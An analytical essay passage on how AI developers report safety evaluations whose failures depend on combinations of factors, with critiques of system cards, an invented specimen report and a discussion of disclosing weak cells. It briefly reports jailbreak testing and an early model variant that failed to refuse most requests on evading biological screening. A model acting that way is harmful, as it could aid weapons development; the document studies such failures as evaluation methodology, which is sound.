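To make the count, researchers could collect unsafe conversations from testing and real use, then change one condition at a time back to a safe level. If the unsafe rate fell sharply, that condition would count as necessary. The researchers would have to sample several responses to each version and decide how large a fall counts as sharp. They would also need to define factors consistently. For example, a failure in M3-Test involves two conditions if "strong blur" is one level, but up to four if the kind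 and strength of each change are separate factors.

The answer would affect how much testing is needed. In the 200-cell example, a 50-test pairwise array combines each harm category and framing with only one of the four contexts. If a failure occurs only with a specific combination of all three factors, a randomly chosen array has a one in four chance of including that combination. The screen described earlier, with 30 prompts per test, would flag a cell with a 20 percent unsafe rate 96 percent of the time if the array included it, but about 24 percent of the time overall.

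## Reporting results that depend on several factors

Readers learn about an interaction only if the published results include the combinations in which it appears. A developer can test every combination of four factors and then publish a table that averages over three of them.

### What system cards separate and what they average

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 nearly provides a crossed table for its election integrity test, with results for single messages and whole conversations on both the API and claude.ai. For single harmful messages, the harmless response rate was 99.67 percent (±0.66 points) on the API and 100 percent on claude.ai. In conversations, the model responded appropriately 90 percent of the time (±5 points) on the API and 88 percent (±6 points) on claude.ai.

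In the card's results for conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model scored 34 points higher on claude.ai than on the API. For elections, it scored 2 points lower on claude.ai, so the two gaps differ by 36 points. If both self-harm scores had margins of 14 points, the combined margin would be about 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tests use different material, which could account for some of the difference. The card reports the two subjects in separate sections and does not compare them.

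The election table gives no margin of error for scores of 100 percent. With no failures in 300 harmful prompts, the unsafe rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

Other tests in the card combine more results into a single figure. In one, Anthropic gave the model 112 harmful computer tasks in three areas: surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic reports only the overall refusal rate, which was 85.71 percent for Mythos 5.1. That would mean the model refused 96 tasks, and the 16 it didn't refuse could be spread across the three areas or all be in one.

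The comparison between models also mixes different thinking settings. The rate for the Mythos models comes from tests with extended thinking on, while the rate for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 averages tests with and without it. Sonnet 5's average was 84.68 percent, so its rate with thinking could be anything from 69 to 100 percent. The card describes Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5 as comparable, but readers can't tell which refuses more often under the same conditions.

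In a test of malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 percent of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6 percent. The card reports that each model was given 61 requests ten times each, but it includes no margins of error. If all 610 responses from each model were independent, the margin of error on the 6.7-point difference would be about 4 points. If the ten responses to a request always agreed, it would be about 12 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Using the same requests for both models may narrow either margin, but only Anthropic has the data to calculate by how much.

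Anthropic's test of political even-handedness covers 150 topics and nine types of task with 1,350 pairs of prompts, exactly enough for one pair per combination. The card reports that the API score rose from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5 to 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. It attributes the gain to two types of task, humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, but gives no score for either. Reporting the change in score for each of the nine types of task would have let readers see the interaction between model and task.

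OpenAI gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreak prompts in its GPT-6 Astra card. For attackers that adapt over several turns, it plots the model's success against the number of attempts, which is more informative than a single score. But OpenAI ran its main safety tests without system-level safeguards and its tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections turned on. A gap between the two sets of scores could come from the protections, the prompts or the stricter rules for teenagers.

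OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* describes another factor, reasoning setting, that the company holds at one level in each type of test. OpenAI runs safety tests at the lowest setting because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices are sensible for their purposes, but they leave safety untested at the highest setting, which a skilled attacker would probably choose.

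Some publishers leave out failure rates. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) gave automated safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers could see whether a category had improved but not how often the model failed. Version 1.0 of MLCommons' AILuminate gives each system an overall grade from "Poor" to "Excellent" and a grade for each of 12 hazard categories. Most grades depend on how a system compares with reference models. The grades are useful for choosing between products, but they can't show whether a category's failures come from one framing.

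### What existing guidance asks for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced model cards, asked developers to report results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. The factors included groups of people, the instruments that captured the data, and environmental conditions such as lighting. In one example, a program that detects smiles in photographs had a much higher false discovery rate (the share of detected smiles that were not smiles) for older men than for other combinations of age and gender.

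Later AI guidance focuses more on documenting each test than on testing factors in combination. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to report which model version they tested, which safeguards were active and how uncertain the results are. These details let a reader identify the combination of conditions that produced a score. The NIST guidance from Keller and colleagues covers how far a score applies beyond the questions tested. A developer could follow both without reporting whether the factors interact.

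The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five examples can help a regulator understand a test, but they are unlikely to include a rare combination of factors. If 1 percent of a test's conversations came from a combination in which the model behaved badly, a random sample of five would include none of them 95 percent of the time.

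Epidemiologists have more specific rules. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, advise researchers to report the following:

- the risk for every combination of the two exposures, relative to one shared reference group, with the number of cases
- the effect of one exposure at each level of the other
- the interaction on both the additive and the multiplicative scale, with confidence intervals
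- the variables for which the analysis adjusted

A reader with this information can recalculate the interaction and see whether it depends on the scale. The same rules work for unsafe responses, but they need two additions because a judge can make different errors in different cells and an AI evaluation usually leaves many cells untested.

### A specimen report

Suppose a developer tests a model on two harm categories (fraud and self-harm), two framings (plain question and fiction), two contexts (first message and after twenty turns), and two system prompts (none and the developer's own). These make 16 cells. The developer tests 12, omitting the four that combine fraud with its system prompt. All tests use the lowest reasoning setting, English only, and no tools. The developer randomly assigns 300 different requests to each tested cell, collects one response per request, and excludes no responses.

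Each entry in the first table gives the number of unsafe responses out of 300, the rate and a 95 percent interval:

| Harm category and framing | First message, no system prompt | After twenty turns, no system prompt | First message, system prompt | After twenty turns, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, plain question | 3: 1.0% (0.3–2.9) | 5: 1.7% (0.7–3.8) | Not tested | Not tested |
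| Fraud, fiction | 4: 1.3% (0.5–3.4) | 7: 2.3% (1.1–4.7) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-harm, plain question | 3: 1.0% (0.3–2.9) | 6: 2.0% (0.9–4.3) | 0: 0% (0–1.3) | 3: 1.0% (0.3–2.9) |
| Self-harm, fiction | 6: 2.0% (0.9–4.3) | 45: 15.0% (11.4–19.5) | 2: 0.7% (0.2–2.4) | 15: 5.0% (3.1–8.1) |

The tests include 23 of the 24 pairs of levels, so two-way coverage is 96 percent. Three-way coverage is 88 percent (28 of 32), and four-way coverage is 75 percent (12 of 16). The missing pair is fraud with the system prompt, which is more useful for readers to know than the 96 percent figure.

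The second table gives the main effects of interest on both scales, again with 95 percent intervals. On the odds scale, the first three rows are ratios of odds ratios, and the last is an ordinary odds ratio:

| Comparison | Percentage points | Odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction of framing and context: self-harm, no system prompt | +12.0 (7.2 to 16.8) | 4.3 (0.8 to 22) |
| Interaction of framing and context: fraud, no system prompt | +0.3 (−2.5 to 3.2) | 1.1 (0.2 to 7.0) |
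| Interaction of framing and context: self-harm, system prompt | +3.3 (0.5 to 6.2) | Undefined (a cell has no failures) |
| Effect of the system prompt on late, fictional self-harm requests | −10.0 (−14.7 to −5.3) | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.55) |

If the developer published only one scale, readers' conclusions from the first row would depend on which one it was. The interaction in percentage points is clearly above zero, but the interval on the odds scale includes 1, the value for no interaction. The odds estimate is imprecise because the three safer cells have only 15 failures in total.

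The third table shows the weights behind the average and the results of a human check. The traffic shares come from an invented sample of real conversations on the two subjects without a system prompt. People who don't know the cell or the judge's label read every response that the judge labeled unsafe, plus 100 from each cell that it labeled safe:

| Cell | Share of traffic | Judge: unsafe | People agreed | Missed in 100 labeled safe |
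|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, plain, first | 50% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fraud, fiction, first | 3% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Fraud, plain, late | 10% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fraud, fiction, late | 2% | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Self-harm, plain, first | 24% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-harm, fiction, first | 4% | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Self-harm, plain, late | 6% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Self-harm, fiction, late | 1% | 45 | 43 | 4 |
| Self-harm, plain, first, system prompt | – | 0 | – | 0 |
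| Self-harm, fiction, first, system prompt | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Self-harm, plain, late, system prompt | – | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-harm, fiction, late, system prompt | – | 15 | 14 | 1 |

Without a system prompt, the average unsafe rate is 3.3 percent if the eight cells are weighted equally and 1.3 percent if they are weighted by traffic. Most of the difference comes from the worst cell, which has a weight of 12.5 percent in the first average and 1 percent in the second.

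The judge missed more unsafe responses in the worst cell than elsewhere. If 4 percent of the 255 responses it labeled safe there were unsafe, that adds about 10 failures to the 43 that people confirmed. The corrected failure rate is 17.7 percent, and the same correction raises the self-harm interaction from 12.0 to 15.1 points. The report should state that the intervals in the first two tables don't include judge error. Finding no misses in 100 responses doesn't rule out a miss rate of 3 percent, so the true rates in the other cells could be a few points higher than the table shows.

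### Wording the claim

A developer with these results could easily publish claims that are too broad:

| Typical claim | Corrected claim |
|---|---|
| "The model is robust to fictional framing, with a harmless response rate of 98.7 percent." | "Without a system prompt, 1.3 percent of responses to fictional fraud requests in first messages were unsafe (4 of 300). For self-harm requests after twenty turns, the rate was 15.0 percent with fiction (45 of 300) and 2.0 percent with plain questions (6 of 300)." |
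| "Our system prompt protects users in long conversations." | "After twenty turns, the system prompt reduced the unsafe rate for fictional self-harm requests from 15.0 to 5.0 percent. We did not test its effect on fraud requests." |

The 98.7 percent figure is correct, but it covers only fictional fraud requests in first messages. The corrected claims are longer because they name the levels of the other factors. A one-sentence summary could say that the model's unsafe rate was below 3 percent in 10 of the 12 tested combinations and reached 15 percent in one.

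Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 carefully describes the model's election results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error. The Fable 5.1 card is less careful in its tables. It prints the best score in bold and explains in a note that this ignores the margin of error, but many readers will look at the bold type and skip the note.

### Why the worst cell looks worse than it is

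Naming the worst cell creates a statistical problem of its own. Suppose all 200 cells in a test have a true unsafe rate of 2 percent, and the tester collects 50 independent responses in each. A cell reaches an observed rate of 10 percent if it has at least five failures. The chance of this for any one cell is 1 minus the chance of four or fewer:

1 − (0.3642 + 0.3716 + 0.1858 + 0.0607 + 0.0145) = 0.0032.

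The terms in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two, three and four failures. Because 0.32 percent is so small, a cell with a 10 percent rate seems to need an explanation. But the chance that at least one of the 200 cells gets there is

1 − (1 − 0.0032)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.47.

Almost half of such tests would therefore produce a cell that appears to fail at at least five times its true rate. On average, the worst cell would have 4.6 failures, an observed rate of 9.1 percent. The error comes from reporting the highest of 200 results as if it were the only one, not from how the tester collected the data.

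New data correct for the luck that led the tester to choose the cell, because luck in the first round has no influence on the second. If the tester sends 300 new requests to the chosen cell, a true rate of 2 percent would produce about 6 failures and rarely more than 12. A true rate of 10 percent would produce about 30 and rarely fewer than 20. The tester should report the new rate by itself, because combining 5 failures in the first 50 responses with 6 in the next 300 would give 3.1 percent, which still includes some of the first round's luck.

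The same effect can make a useless fix look successful. Suppose a developer measures a rate of 10 percent in one cell, changes the model, tests the cell again with new requests and gets 2 percent. If the true rate was 2 percent all along, the change did nothing. To avoid this mistake, the developer can run the new requests on both the old and the new model.

The specimen's worst cell had 45 failures in 300, which would be practically impossible by chance if all 12 cells had a true failure rate of 2 percent. The estimate of 15.0 percent may still be slightly high because it is the largest of 12, and a second sample would show by how much.

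### One number or many

Companies deciding whether to release a model and people comparing dozens of models need a summary, because nobody can weigh 200 rates at once. The usual summary is a single safety score, which discards the information most relevant to identifying a dangerous combination of factors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also found no good evidence that an average over its four benchmarks was reliable enough for such decisions.

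A decision rule can use a full table of results and still give a yes-or-no answer. For example, a developer could decide in advance to release a model only if its traffic-weighted unsafe rate is below 2 percent and no cell's interval extends above 10 percent. Without a system prompt, the specimen model passes the first test at 1.3 percent but fails the second, because the worst cell's interval reaches 19.5 percent. With the system prompt, the highest interval in the tested cells ends at 8.1 percent, but the developer still can't approve the release because it never tested fraud with the system prompt. An overall score alone would not show the worst cell's high interval or the missing fraud test.

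Developers can also present large tables in layers. The web page for *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows a grid with one safety rate for each combination of model and scaffold, and readers can click an entry to see the separate benchmarks. Each rate in the grid is still an average, so a developer using this layout should mark any entry that includes a much worse benchmark result.

Another objection is that long tables can cause false alarms. Someone who dislikes a company can search its results for the worst figure and publicize it, and in the 200-cell example that figure would be misleading almost half the time. Companies that publish more detail would then get worse press than those that publish less. This is a real drawback, and correcting for multiple comparisons helps only readers who understand the correction.

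Developers can reduce this drawback by labeling cells as provisional until they have tested them with new requests, and by stating how many extreme results chance would produce. In the 200-cell example, chance would produce an average of 0.64 cells at 10 percent or more, so one such cell would be unremarkable, but six would be strong evidence of a problem. If cells have very few responses, publishing fewer, larger groups may be better, as long as the developer chose the groups before seeing the results.

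### Factors that nobody listed

No report can cover every factor. The specimen leaves out other languages, images, tools and higher reasoning settings, and a failure might depend on something nobody has thought of. A coverage figure of 96 percent could then give readers more confidence than the tests justify.

Publishing the list of factors next to the coverage figure, including those the developer held at one level, helps outside testers decide what to check. For example, OpenAI's one-sentence statement that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting lets them see that higher settings are worth checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. This general warning is honest but gives outside testers little to act on, whereas a list of untested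 combinations of factor levels would show them where to start.

### Whether to publish weak cells

A table that shows where a model fails could help people who want to make it fail. The seriousness of this risk depends on the harm. If a model responds badly to distressed users late in fictional conversations, publishing that result mostly helps users, families, clinicians and companies that build on the model. If the failure concerns biological weapons, the same detail could save an attacker days of searching.

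Secrecy also has drawbacks. Attackers can search for weak cells themselves, while a hospital or school that buys access to the model usually can't afford to. If developers always withheld their worst results, the published tables would be most misleading about the most serious risks.

One compromise is to delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and four days later sent OpenAI preliminary findings, including that the early variant failed to refuse most requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6 and released the model on November 17. SecureBio described the weakness publicly on December 2, after confirming the fix. The public account names the type of test and the safeguard settings but gives readers nothing they could misuse.

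Developers can also disclose that a weakness exists without saying exactly where. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the company saw both new models become less resistant to jailbreaks and then changed their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for reporting this plainly but noted that the change only partly solved the problem.

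Tiered disclosure extends this approach by giving different readers different levels of detail. The public version could list all the factors, the number of cells tested, the coverage, every cell in low-risk categories, and the number of high-risk cells above a stated limit. Auditors and regulators would receive the full table, the prompts and a sample of responses. They could then check that the public summary matches the data and that the developer withheld cells because they were dangerous rather than embarrassing.

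Current rules let developers withhold some safety details from the public. Under the EU Code of Practice, the AI Office receives the model report, while the public version can be a summary that omits details whose release would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act lets developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the original for five years. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both sets of rules. Neither set requires developers to report results for each combination of factors, so a regulator may receive the same averages as the public. An auditor who wants to check for interactions should therefore ask for the count for every combination,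 including those with no tests.
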